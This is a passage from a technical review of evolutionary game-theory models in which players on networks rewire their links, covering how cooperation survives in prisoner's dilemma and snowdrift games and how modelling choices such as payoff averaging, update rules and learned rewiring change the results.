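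Yet the fastest rewiring did not produce the most cooperators. When w = 0, players never copy each other, so the network splits in two and half the players still cooperate. At u = 0.2, the final share of cooperators rose above half as copying became more common, then collapsed near w = 0.4. Defectors who have lost many partners earn little, so they tend to copy any cooperator they are still linked to, but they have none left to copy if cooperators leave too quickly.

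Santos and colleagues do not find this limit. In their model, cooperators win every run once W is high enough. Defectors can also cut links to one another, and their new links often connect them to cooperators, whose strategy they may then copy.

Lee and colleagues extended partner switching to let defectors leave one another. This slightly increased the number of cooperators when w was small, because defectors kept meeting cooperators who had by then gained many links. When w was larger, defectors took over before this could happen.

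Under the original rule, when w is close to 0, about 75% of links end up between two cooperators, and the rest between two defectors who can never separate. If defectors can leave, all links end up between cooperators, and defectors have no partners. With u = 0.5, this raises the total payoff from 1.75 to 2 points per link, although the number of cooperators is the same.

Predicting these results requires tracking how many links individual players have. Pair approximation, the method behind the rule b/c > k, uses average payoffs for cooperators and defectors. Lee and colleagues found that it predicted cooperation would collapse at much smaller values of u than it did in simulations. They got closer with about 5,200 equations that track the numbers of cooperators and defectors with each possible combination of total links and defecting partners. Even this method failed near the point of collapse.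 At u = 0.5 and w = 0.1, it predicted that cooperators would die out, but they survived in the simulations.

### Choosing partners by reputation or trust

A cooperator who leaves a defector for a stranger may find another defector. If a share x of the population cooperates, finding a cooperator takes 1/x moves on average, or two moves when half the players cooperate and ten when a tenth do. Players who know how others have behaved can avoid this search. Lee and colleagues list reputation among the mechanisms that encourage cooperation, citing a 2008 paper by Fu, Hauert and colleagues on using it to choose partners. To use reputation, however, players need information about people they have never met.

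Players can also rely on their own experience and on introductions from partners they trust. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi, 2008), each player's trust in each partner ranges from 0 to 1. Both players start a new link with trust of 0.5. Trust rises when the partner cooperates and falls when the partner defects. With T = 1.5, S = 0 and ten links, a cooperator's trust in a partner changes by 1/(10 × 1.5), or about 0.07, each time, so eight defections reduce trust in a new partner from 0.5 to 0.

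When a player considers its links, it proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to drop someone with a probability equal to 1 minus its average trust in its partners.
2. It picks a partner, more often one it trusts little.
3. The partner can object. The link breaks with a probability equal to 1 minus the average of their trust in each other.
4. If the link breaks, the player asks a partner it trusts for an introduction, and that partner suggests someone it trusts in turn. If the player is already linked to that person, the search goes one step further, and if that fails too, the player links to someone at random.

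The right to object makes it harder for cooperators to leave defectors who exploit them. If a cooperator's trust in a defector has fallen to 0.1, but the defector, who profits from the link, has a trust of 0.9, the cooperator's attempt to leave succeeds only half the time. If two defectors each have a trust of 0.1, an attempt succeeds 90% of the time. Links between defectors therefore break most easily, much as in the model of Zimmermann and colleagues. Links between cooperators can also break, especially new ones.

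Pestelacci and colleagues simulated 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, over a range of games with R = 1, S = 0, T from 1 to 2 and P from 0 to 1. Cooperation survived in only a small part of this range. Cooperation was more common when players reconsidered their links more often, and less common when they had more links. Players who reconsidered their links in 20% of their updates cooperated about as much as players on fixed networks had in earlier simulations by the same group. Players who did so in 50% or 80% of their updates cooperated clearly more.

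These results are less impressive than those of Santos and colleagues, but the games differ. Many of the games Pestelacci and colleagues tested have a large P, which rewards defectors for meeting one another. Their results still show that cooperators can benefit when players judge partners only by experience, and when partners can refuse to let a link be cut.

Where cooperation survived, introductions also made a player's partners more likely to be linked to one another than in a random network. But cooperation does not require such close-knit groups. In the simulations of Eguíluz and colleagues, they were hardly more common than expected by chance. When defectors instead chose 1% of their new partners from among their partners' partners, these groups became about a hundred times more common, but most of the other results, including the high level of cooperation, changed little.

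## When the willingness to rewire evolves or is learned

In nearly all the models so far, the modeller chose the rewiring rule and every player followed it. Akçay let players' chances of linking to strangers evolve, but not their treatment of defectors. Rules that let players leave defectors often help cooperation, but players might not adopt such a rule if they had a choice. Several groups have tested this by letting players inherit, copy or learn how they treat their links.

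### Speed as an inherited trait

Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, kept the rule of Santos and colleagues, under which players want to leave any partner who defects. But they gave each player its own readiness to act, η, between 0 and 1. When the simulation considers a link that involves a defector, each of the two players contests it with probability η. If both do, their payoffs decide who prevails, as before. If only one does, that player gets its way, and if neither does, the link stays. A cooperator therefore leaves a defector with probability

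η_C η_D p + η_C(1 − η_D),

where p is the cooperator's chance of winning a contest.

A high η helps a defector in two ways. It can leave other defectors sooner, and it can resist when a cooperator tries to leave. Van Segbroeck and colleagues first fixed η separately for cooperators and defectors, in populations of 1,000 players with 30 links each, W = 2.5 and β = 0.005. With T = 2, p is about 0.46 at the start, which gives these chances that a link moves when the simulation considers it:

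| η of cooperators | η of defectors | C-D link moves | D-D link moves | Cooperation compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | Easier |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Easier |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | Harder |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Harder |

In the last row, only defectors leave defectors, as in the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, yet cooperation was still easier than on a fixed network. Van Segbroeck and colleagues explain that defectors searching for new partners make the number of links per player more unequal, which favours cooperators.

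They then let η evolve. Each player started with a random η, and a player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its η. With W = 5, the outcome depended on T:

- Below T = 1.8 (b/c above 2.25), cooperators won and their η hardly changed. Defectors disappeared so quickly that readiness to leave them made little difference.
- Between T = 1.8 and T = 2.1 (b/c from 2.25 to about 1.9), the two strategies were closely matched, and quick cooperators had a strong advantage.
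- Above T = 2.1, defectors won easily and the pressure for speed weakened.

At every T, in the runs that defectors won, they were quicker to rewire at the end than at the start. Van Segbroeck and colleagues call this an arms race, and point out that a defector and its partner are never both content with their link.

The figures for each strategy come only from the runs it won, 1,000 for each value of T. Some of the shift among cooperators may therefore arise because they could win only in populations that happened to contain quick cooperators.

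The paper concludes that loyalty is an evolutionary disadvantage, and suggests that this may help explain why lasting ties matter less in modern societies. But two cooperators never part, so η affects only links that involve a defector, and the result concerns loyalty to people who defect. Every player can also already tell defectors from cooperators, and evolution changes only how fast they act, so the result doesn't show that players would learn to make this distinction.

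### Populations with many ways of reacting

In *Reacting differently to adverse ties promotes cooperation in social networks* (2009), the same group moved to the active linking model of Pacheco and colleagues, in which links form and dissolve at set rates. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2010) review this work and extend it to other social dilemmas in *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*. They find that cooperation increases with the number of ways in which players respond to bad partners. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2011) report that this always holds, and that the surviving cooperators keep the full range of response types.

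The effective payoff matrix may explain why variety survives. The main example of Pacheco and colleagues (b = 1, c = 0.5) can be changed so that only some cooperators drop defectors quickly, at rate 0.8, while the others drop them at 0.1, the rate for links between cooperators. A possible link between a defector and a quick cooperator then exists 17% of the time, compared with 62% for a slow cooperator. A lone defector earns less than the cooperators only if at least 69% of them are quick. Once the defectors have gone, quick and slow cooperators earn the same, so selection no longer removes the slow ones. Slow cooperators could then become common enough by chance for a new defector to exploit them.

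### Genes for cutting links

Suzuki, Kato and Arita (2008), in *Cyclic coevolution of cooperative behaviors and network structures*, left more to evolution. Each player carries four genes with two settings each. One gene decides whether it cooperates. The other three decide whether it

- adds a link to a random player at every step,
- drops all partners who acted as it did, and
- drops all partners who acted differently.

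A C101 player, for instance, cooperates, adds links and drops defectors. A D110 player defects, adds links and drops other defectors. Most of the 16 types do not single out defectors.

The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma with σ subtracted from every payoff. With T = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, two cooperators earn 0.5 each and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 0.7 and the cooperator loses 0.5. At each step, each player copies all the genes of its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher than it did, with rare mutations. Players then change their links.

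In these conditions, the population of 1,000 often went through cycles. One run illustrates them:

1. At step 389, most players were D110. They kept dropping one another and trying new partners, and had about three links each. A few clusters of C100 cooperators, who add links and never drop any, survived around members with 11 to 35 links.
2. These clusters converted the defectors who happened to connect to them, and by step 415 cooperators filled the population. Players with more links now earned more, so the network kept getting denser.
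3. By step 462 it was dense enough for defectors to exploit almost everyone. Type D100, which never drops a link, had taken over by step 471.
4. Every link then cost its players 0.5 per step. Mutants of type D110 escaped this cost by dropping other defectors, and the network was sparse again by about step 480.

Cooperation thus took about 70 steps to build a dense network, which fell apart in fewer than 20.

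Strategy-dependent cutting evolved here, but among defectors. The C101 strategy, which cuts links to defectors, did not spread because it also cut off its own converts. A defector who copies a C101 neighbour has just defected, so the two players' last actions differ and their link is cut. The convert loses its only known cooperating partner. Szolnoki and Perc's deletion rule protects this link.

Cycles were most frequent at T = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, averaging 4.9 in 500 steps. Cooperation was highest, at 83%, with T = 1.05 and σ = 0.3. When T and σ were both high, the population soon settled into defection with hardly any links, and never recovered. The cycles often ended this way, or in a dense cooperative network from which they occasionally restarted. Doubling the population made no important difference, but with ten times as many mutations, more than half of the runs quickly ended in defection.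 If players could drop at most ten links of each kind per step, the network became denser with each cycle.

### When cooperators do drop defectors

In *Coevolution of Game Strategies, Game Structures and Network Structures*, Suzuki and Arita used the same link genes in a game whose set of strategies can grow. Strategies are numbered from 1 to 20, and two players with the same number each earn that number. If their numbers differ by one, the lower-numbered player exploits the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If they differ by more, both earn nothing. Each game also subtracts 1.5 from a player's payoff. Players start with strategies 1 and 2, and mutations can add higher ones.

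On fixed networks, everyone was playing strategy 1 within 100 steps, whether players had 2 links or 50. When players could change their links, the population also tended toward strategy 1, and defectors kept leaving one another. But small clusters playing strategy 3 or 4 sometimes emerged and spread. Strategy 1 players could not exploit them because the strategy numbers were too far apart, and cluster members kept partners like themselves and dropped all others. Clusters playing strategy 2 with the same linking rule also spread in later cycles.

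So cooperators did evolve to drop defectors here. After costs, strategies 1 and 2 earn exactly what defectors and cooperators earned in the earlier model with T = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, except that an exploited cooperator now loses 1.8 instead of 0.5. This larger loss may be why cooperators drop defectors, even though they give up the chance to convert them. Suzuki and Arita did not test this explanation, and their mutation rate was also higher.

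Once a high-numbered strategy had taken over, players with more links earned more, so the gene for dropping players who acted differently gradually switched off. The network grew dense, the next strategy down invaded, and the process repeated until most players were back at strategy 1. In this model, selection removes the defence against defectors when few defectors are left.

### Learning whom to leave

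Copying spreads the behaviour of successful neighbours, whereas in reinforcement learning players adjust to their own rewards. In Q-learning, a common form, a player keeps updating an estimate of how rewarding each action is in each situation, called a state, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini applied this to links, while players still copied strategies by the Fermi rule. When the simulation considers a link, each player sees whether the other is a cooperator or a defector and chooses to keep or cut the link. If either cuts it, one of the two, chosen by coin flip, gets a new random partner. Each player's reward is the payoff from one game on the resulting link, or 0 for the player left without one.

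In their hardest game (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1), with half the population cooperating, the average rewards are as follows if the partner wants to keep the link:

| Player | Partner | Reward for keeping | Reward for cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperator | Defector | −1 | 0 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defector | Defector | 0 | 0.5 |

Keeping links to cooperators and cutting links to defectors is the better choice in every row. This rule, known as Out-for-Tat, became dominant in the simulations, and full cooperation followed if links changed fast enough relative to strategies. Cooperation developed more slowly when the rule had to be learned than when it was imposed from the start, and having more links also slowed it.

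Until everyone cooperated, some players kept every partner, however that partner played. Leung and colleagues call this loyalty and see it as the main obstacle to cooperation. The rewards explain more simply why defectors would behave this way. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector who cuts another defector earns x on average, so when cooperators are rare it gets almost no reward to learn from.

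Fan, Leung and Turrini, in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2025), removed copying altogether. Their 100 players start on a complete network and learn three decisions with a method called Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning:

| Decision | State | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to play | The partner's last action | Cooperate or defect |
| Whether to break a link | The partner's last action | Break or keep |
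| Whether to form a link | The player's own last action | Accept or refuse |

Both players must agree to form a link, but either can break one. Players receive payoffs only from the game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 0, S = −1), so they judge decisions about links by their total payoff over the rest of the 1,500-game episode.

Players learned to defect within about 500 episodes. Up to episode 7,000, they increasingly learned to accept all strangers and to leave defectors. Then many learned Tit-for-Tat, which repeats the partner's last action, and after about 10,000 episodes the whole population cooperated. When players were matched at random, defection took over. These results are averages of 200 simulations.

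Partner choice thus emerged before cooperation did, and without any rule that favoured it. But stable cooperation took a lot of experience, about 300,000 games per player at about 30 games per episode. Players also know more than they would in ordinary Tit-for-Tat, because the simulation stores one last action per player, whoever it was aimed at. Someone who defects against one partner therefore looks like a defector to all of them, which is a simple form of public reputation.

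Russell, Leung and Turrini also found that learners develop Out-for-Tat without a built-in rule. In the first interactions of a relationship, they defected and stayed with their partner whatever it did. They reciprocated and left defectors only in later rounds.

### A learned rule with a built-in bias

Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, let players learn both how to play and when to leave, separately for each partner. The state is the number of players in the pair who cooperated (0, 1 or 2). The reward for how they play is the payoff from that partner, while the reward for the decision to leave is the total payoff from that partner since the last opportunity to rewire, which comes every RC rounds.

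Only a player who cooperated while its partner defected may leave that partner. In the main version, it then looks for someone who behaves as it does, so players who mostly cooperate look for other cooperators. Much of the discrimination is thus built into the rule, and players learn only whether to use it.

The networks had 50,000 players with an average of four links each. When players could rewire every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative for most values of b/c down to about 6.6. With RC = 100, cooperation fell sharply once b/c dropped below about 7.7. With RC = 10,000, it partly recovered, but only in easier games.

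Comparisons at b/c ≈ 6.6 separate the effect of leaving a partner from that of finding a new one. Players who cut links at random, with a probability of 10%, reached almost full cooperation if they could rewire every round and choose cooperators as new partners. This advantage disappeared when rewiring was rarer, while cooperation among Q-learners who could choose cooperators stayed above 80% at every value of RC. Learning when to leave was therefore most useful when players could rarely rewire.

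It is less clear what the players learned. In the sample values Weng and Lee give, staying scores 0.92 and leaving 0.14 after mutual defection. After mutual cooperation, leaving scores 0.65 and staying 0.28, so both preferences are the reverse of Out-for-Tat. Only a player who has just been exploited is allowed to leave, and for that player staying (0.41) and leaving (0.38) score almost the same. The same sample favours defection in all three states, so it cannot be typical of a population where nearly everyone cooperates.

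### Fixed personalities

Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, gave players personality traits that they neither copy nor learn. Extraversion sets how many partners a player wants, from 1 to 10. Openness sets how widely it searches beyond its partners' partners. Agreeableness, a number A between 0 and 1, is the player's initial chance of cooperating. After that, its chance of cooperating with a partner is a weighted average of A and the share of times that partner has cooperated with it. If A = 0.6 and the partner has cooperated three times out of four, the chance is 0.72 when A has a weight of 0.2, and 0.63 when the weight is 0.8.

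Players cut links only when they have more than 80% of the partners they want, and they are more likely to drop those who have defected against them. After a 2-point deduction per game, a player ends up with −2 points when exploited and 1 point from mutual cooperation, so each defection counts as much as two cooperative acts.

Agreeable players did well only when others responded to their behavior. After 300 rounds in a population of 100, the correlation between agreeableness and payoff was 0.72 when history dominated, 0.24 when history and personality counted equally, and −0.75 when personality dominated. The rule for cutting links was the same in all three cases, so dropping the worst partners was not enough to make cooperation benefit the individual. Players also had to stop cooperating with partners who defected.

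Linked players were only weakly similar in agreeableness, with a correlation that reached just 0.17 even in populations with many agreeable players. Extraversion helped in cooperative populations, but where most players were disagreeable, extraverts lost the most. Abián and colleagues tested only one set of payoffs, and since personalities never spread, their results cannot show which personalities would evolve.

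### What players need to know

All these models give players some information that distinguishes defectors from cooperators:

| Model | What a player knows about a partner | What it knows about a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Van Segbroeck and colleagues (2008) | Its current strategy | Nothing, except that it is a neighbour of the old partner |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Its last action | Nothing |
| Leung and colleagues | Its current strategy | Nothing |
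| Fan and colleagues | Its last action, towards anyone | Nothing |
| Weng and Lee | What both did in their own games, and the payoff | Whether it mostly cooperates |
| Abián and colleagues | All its past actions towards the player | Nothing, unless they have met before |

The learning models would give a different result if players could not see their partner's strategy and had to treat all partners alike. In the hardest game of Leung and colleagues, a cooperator would then earn 2x − 1 on average by keeping a random partner, where x is the fraction of cooperators, and half as much by cutting the link. If cooperators were a minority, both payoffs would be negative, so cooperators would learn to cut every link, including those with one another. Defectors would earn 2x by keeping a partner and x by cutting, so they would learn to keep every link. Links between cooperators would then break as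 fast as links between cooperators and defectors, and under very fast rewiring that is not enough to make cooperation stable. If cooperators were a majority, everyone would learn to keep every partner, and the network would stop changing.

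## Modelling choices that change the result

Russell and colleagues note that the effect of changing partners depends on how players copy strategies, how links break and how fast each process runs. Speed affects cooperation in several of the models already discussed. Cooperation benefits from a long interval τ between link additions in Szolnoki and Perc's model, a large W in Santos and colleagues' model, and frequent switching in Su and colleagues' star example. Less visible choices can matter just as much, such as how a model combines the results of many games into one score.

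### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

Most of the models so far add up a player's payoffs over all its links. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) shows that adding a constant a to T, R, P and S can then change the outcome, even though it doesn't change the incentives in a single game. A player with k links gains ak in total, so the gap between the scores of two players with different numbers of links changes, and so does the chance that one copies the other. If payoffs are averaged over links instead, every player gains a and the gap stays the same.

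Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, used this effect to test why uneven fixed networks help cooperators. He charged every player a cost h per game in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that T = 1.5 and that half of each player's partners cooperate:

| Player | Total, h = 0 | Total, h = 0.5 | Average, h = 0 | Average, h = 0.5 |
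|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with 20 partners | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defector with 4 partners | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A well-connected cooperator is ahead only if payoffs are summed and taking part in a game reduces a player's payoff only slightly, because its lead comes from the number of games it plays. A well-connected defector has the same advantage at first, but loses it once its partners copy it and defect too.

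Masuda's simulations had 5,000 players with an average of eight links. On a network where everyone had eight links, h made no difference. On a scale-free network, hubs led the spread of cooperation only while h was below about 0.24. The scale-free network had more cooperators than the equal-link network for T up to 1.4 at h = 0.3 and up to 1.1 at h = 0.6, but not for any T at h = 1. Above h = 2, players with few links lost the least and kept their initial strategies for a very long time, so about half the population was still cooperating after 5,000 rounds whatever the value of T. Anyone who stopped the simulation there could mistake slow change for stable cooperation.

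Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, give an exact result for a large star network under weak selection, where players compare themselves with a random neighbour. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > 3 when payoffs are summed, but does not favour it at any b/c when payoffs are averaged. Averaging changes the game each player faces, because a leaf that cooperates still pays the full cost c but raises the average payoff of a hub with N leaves by only about b/N.

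Luthi and colleagues point out that someone with many contacts probably sees each of them less often, which averaging payoffs roughly captures. Summing payoffs reflects that some people manage to maintain more relationships than others. Luthi and colleagues also proposed a modified sum, based on the minimum payoff that players can guarantee themselves, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. With this sum, adding a constant to every payoff no longer changes the results, and their simulations still produced a fair amount of cooperation on very uneven networks.

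### Averaged payoffs when links can change

In the active linking simulations of Yoshino and Masuda, described earlier, cooperation survived payoff averaging under every copying rule they tried except birth-death updating. This is somewhat unexpected, because rewiring rules that favour cooperators usually give them more links, and averaging might be expected to remove much of that benefit.

The formula for fast active linking suggests why averaging payoffs over links does not eliminate cooperation. With the model's rates and payoffs (R = 0.5, S = −0.5, T = 1 and P = 0) and an even split between strategies, about 87% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 29% of a defector's. A cooperator therefore earns an average of 0.37 per link and a defector 0.29. Averaging removes the advantage cooperators get from having more links, but not the advantage they get from having more cooperative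 partners.

In the same calculation with averaged payoffs, cooperators earn more than defectors only while they make up between 17% and 64% of the population. Above 64%, even defectors who lose partners quickly keep enough cooperators as partners to earn more than cooperators do. A large population that starts with more than 17% cooperators should therefore settle into a mixture of the two strategies. With summed payoffs, it would reach full cooperation from any start above about 18%. In the simulations, which had 100 players, chance could still lead either strategy to take over the whole population.

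### Who copies whom

Under birth-death updating, a chosen player passes its strategy to a random partner, and players with many links are more likely to be that partner. If cooperators have more links, they have their strategy replaced more often. This effect matters more when links can change.

Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, isolated this effect. His simulations had 1,000 players who started with eight links each, half of them cooperators, in the weak prisoner's dilemma. With probability w, the simulation considered a random link and, if it joined two defectors, moved one end to a random player. Otherwise a strategy update took place, under one of three rules:

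- The focal player, chosen at random, may copy a random partner.
- A random partner may copy the focal player.
- The simulation picks a random link and decides by chance which of its two players may copy the other.

All three rules used the Fermi formula, with β = 1 in the main runs. They gave the same level of cooperation when links never changed. With w = 0.5 (W = 1) or w = 0.99 (W = 99), cooperators survived up to the highest temptation under the first rule, the lowest under the second, and an intermediate level under the third. At T = 1.3, a little rewiring was enough for cooperation to evolve when focal players copied their partners, but rewiring did not help when partners copied focal players.

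The difference arises because focal players more often pick well-connected partners, as already seen in the simulations of Wu and colleagues. If cooperators have 12 links each and defectors 4, the first rule gives cooperation three chances to spread for every one that defection gets, and the second rule gives defection three for every one that cooperation gets. Picking links directly gives both strategies the same chance.

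Takesue set β to 0, so that payoffs had no influence, and the effect still occurred. A small amount of rewiring led to full cooperation if focal players copied others, while rewiring suppressed cooperation if others copied them. When the simulation picked links instead of focal players, neither strategy had an advantage. On fixed scale-free networks with β = 0, all three rules gave the same result because a player's strategy could not affect its number of links.

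This weakens the evidence from simulations in which cooperation does best under weak selection. In most of them, the focal player is the one who copies, and Takesue suggests that this choice contributed to the results of Santos and colleagues, among others. It cannot explain the results of Yoshino and Masuda under the Fermi rule, because in their version one member of the chosen pair always copies the other. Each strategy then has the same chance to spread, apart from the effect of payoffs.

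### Why moderate selection can be the worst case

Takesue also varied the selection strength β at T = 1.3. When focal players copied others, cooperators needed more frequent rewiring to take over at moderate β than at low or high β. The same pattern appeared when the simulation picked links. When focal players were copied by others, cooperators survived only under strong selection.

When β is low, payoffs hardly matter, and cooperators benefit from serving as models more often. As β rises, payoffs begin to override that advantage, and at the start of a run they favour defectors. With eight links and half of all partners cooperating, a cooperator earns 4 and a defector earns 5.2. Rewiring later gives some cooperators many more links, and they can then earn more than any defector nearby. Strong selection protects these cooperators because they almost never copy a partner who earns less. Under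 moderate selection, cooperators lose some of the benefit of serving as models more often, and those with many links still sometimes copy partners who earn less.

If focal players are copied, the first effect works against cooperators, so only high payoffs can protect them. Takesue checked whether well-connected players kept cooperating, using T = 1.3, w = 0.5 and β = 1. After 10,000 steps, these players were more likely than others to be cooperators under all three rules. After another 10,000 steps, the same players were still more cooperative than others when focal players copied, but the difference was no longer reliable when focal players were copied.

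More frequent rewiring does not always increase cooperation. When focal players were copied and T was only 1.05, cooperation first rose with w and then fell. Fast rewiring gives defectors more chances to find cooperators, and it gives cooperators extra links that make their strategy more likely to be overwritten.

On fixed networks, by contrast, earlier work that Takesue cites found that an intermediate selection strength supports cooperation best. A selection strength β that worked well on a fixed network may therefore be a poor choice once links can change.

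### When everyone acts at once

In *Prisoner's dilemma on co-evolving networks under perfect rationality*, Biely, Dragosits and Thurner model 1,000 players that choose the action that should give the highest payoff in the next round, instead of copying others. Each player assumes that its partners will repeat their last action. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, a donation game with b/c = 4. Each player gets to act with probability p_u in each round. A player that acts can drop up to six partners that defected. If it decides to cooperate, it can also add up to six new partners from its partners' partners, but defectors cannot add links.

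Even a selfish player can therefore benefit from cooperating, because it must cooperate to gain new partners. Defecting gains one point per existing partner, whatever that partner does. Six new cooperating partners would bring 6 × 3 = 18 points, so a player surrounded by cooperators should cooperate while it has fewer than 18 links and defect once it has more.

If everyone acts in every round (p_u = 1), the population goes through regular cycles. When players have few links, they all cooperate to gain more, and the network becomes denser. They all have enough partners at about the same time, so they defect together. Their links then disappear and the cycle starts again. The average number of links per player swings between about 4 and 13.

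Lowering p_u damps the cycles, because players no longer overreact together. At p_u = 0.1, the share of cooperators varies within a range of about 12 percentage points. Average cooperation is highest, at about 75%, near p_u = 0.6. At higher values, players often guess wrongly what their partners will do next, and at lower values they are slow to leave defectors. When players can change only four links at a time instead of six, the best value of p_u rises to about 0.7.

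The result also depends on how many links players can change and on the value of P. When players could drop and add only one partner at a time, most defected and had about 1.3 links each. When P was high enough for defectors to keep their links to one another, cooperation collapsed. The rule also gives cooperators a large advantage because only they can form links. Biely and colleagues' claim to have resolved the dilemma among rational players depends on that assumption.

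Simultaneous updating does not always change the outcome. When Takesue had all 1,000 players act in each round, with rewiring allowed, his three copying rules still ranked in the same order.

### Long cooperation and sudden collapse

Cycles can also arise when only one link changes at a time. *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross, 2009) reports them in a population of 100,000 players with an average of 20 links. The players play the snowdrift game, with T = 1, R = 0.6, S = 0.2 and P = 0, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

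At each step, the simulation picks a random link of any type. With probability p, it rewires the link, and otherwise one of the two players copies the other's strategy. Who copies whom and who keeps a broken C-D link both depend on the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across the whole population. When a C-D link breaks, the player with the more successful strategy is more likely to keep it and reconnect it to a random player. C-C and D-D links break just as often, with a coin flip deciding who keeps them. The rewiring rule therefore favours cooperators only when they are earning more on average.

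In the main runs, payoffs had a strong effect on links and a weak effect on copying. If one strategy led by 0.1 points on average, its players kept a broken C-D link 95% of the time, but their strategy won only 50.25% of copying events. The outcome depended on p:

1. With slow rewiring, cooperators and defectors coexisted at a steady level.
2. With faster rewiring, the share of cooperators began to cycle.
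3. With faster rewiring still, nearly everyone cooperated for long periods, until defection suddenly spread and the cycle began again.

A small lead for cooperators sets off the rise in cooperation. They keep more links, more of those links join cooperators to one another, and their lead grows. But when nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator who copies a defector turns many C-C links into C-D links at once. The average payoff of defectors jumps, and they spread before rewiring can separate the two groups. The long cooperative periods require about 20 rewired links per copying event. Each copying event also changes the type of about 20 links, so rewiring and copying then affect links at about the same rate.

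Population size determines how long cooperation lasts. In the equations for an infinite population, each cooperative period is longer than the last, so at a random moment the population is almost certain to be cooperating. In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually let defectors spread again, though this typically takes longer in larger populations. But populations of about 100 or fewer can reach full cooperation and stay there, because the last defector may disappear, leaving no defectors to copy.

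Small populations had the opposite effect in the model of Eguíluz and colleagues, where they ended in full defection more often than large ones. In both models, a population cannot leave a state in which everyone plays the same strategy, because there are no mutations to bring the lost strategy back. Small populations are more likely to reach such a state by chance, and which one they reach depends on the model.

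Players also need information from far away for the long cooperative periods to appear. When they judged strategies only by the payoffs of nearby players, the share of cooperators still cycled, but over a smaller range. The results may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. When cooperators are rare after a collapse in the snowdrift game, they earn more per encounter with a defector than defectors do, which helps them recover. In a donation game they would earn less.

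### What the weak prisoner's dilemma leaves out

The models of Szolnoki and Perc, Zimmermann and colleagues, and Takesue all use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which S = P = 0. Masuda points out that this game lies on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Players still gain by exploiting a cooperator, but a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting.

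The difference is largest when cooperators are rare, as the earlier formula for a defector's lead in a well-mixed population shows:

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

With T = 1.5 and R = 1, S is 0 in the weak prisoner's dilemma and −0.5 in the donation game, where these payoffs correspond to b/c = 3.

| Share of cooperators | Defector's lead, weak game | Defector's lead, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
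| 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Selection against cooperators almost disappears as they become rare in the weak prisoner's dilemma, but stays just as strong in the donation game. In the weak game, a few cooperators can therefore survive until rewiring brings them together.

The simplification also affects hubs. A cooperator with three cooperating partners and ten defecting ones earns 3 in the weak game, where its defecting partners don't reduce its payoff. In this donation game it earns 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, less than a defector with no cooperating partners. A rule that sends defectors to random players is therefore less harmful to well-connected cooperators in the weak game. Szolnoki and Perc's tests with negative S, described earlier, show that this difference can quickly matter when new links are frequent.

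Some results hold when the game changes. Masuda repeated his simulations with the donation game and again found that participation costs removed the advantage of scale-free networks.

### Three meanings of "cooperation wins"

Even if two papers use the same model, they may measure success differently:

| Measure | Usual starting point | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Final share of cooperators | Often an even split | The average share at the end, over many runs |
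| Probability of full cooperation | Often an even split | The fraction of runs in which everyone ends up cooperating |
| Fixation probability | One cooperator among defectors | Whether a lone cooperator takes over more often than a lone defector would, or more often than 1/N |

The final share of cooperators and the probability of full cooperation agree only if every run ends with everyone playing the same strategy. If six runs out of ten end in full cooperation and four in full defection, both are 60%. If all ten runs settle at 60% cooperators, the final share is 60% but the probability of full cooperation is zero. Santos and colleagues describe the same results in the text as the share of surviving cooperators and in the figure caption as the fraction of runs ending in full cooperation. The distinction makes little difference in a model where one strategy nearly always takes over.

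Averaging the share of cooperators over time can also hide how it changes. Biely and colleagues caution against this when the share follows regular cycles, since the population may spend little time near the average.

The starting share of cooperators matters even more. Wu and colleagues found that the final share depended strongly on whether the population began above or below the threshold x*. In the earlier example with x* = 2/7, a population of 100 that starts evenly split should end in full cooperation under fast rewiring. If it starts with a single cooperator, cooperation would first have to spread to about 28 others while cooperators earn less than defectors, which would almost never happen under strong selection. This example would be a success for cooperation by the first two measures but a failure by the third.

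Cooperation can also satisfy the third measure when lone cooperators usually die out. Suppose that in a population of 100, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.012 and a lone defector with probability 0.008. Selection favours cooperation by either version of the measure, since 0.012 exceeds both 0.008 and 1/100, but the lone cooperator still dies out 98.8% of the time. If rare mutations introduce each strategy equally often, the population spends 60% of its time in full cooperation and nearly all the rest in full defection.

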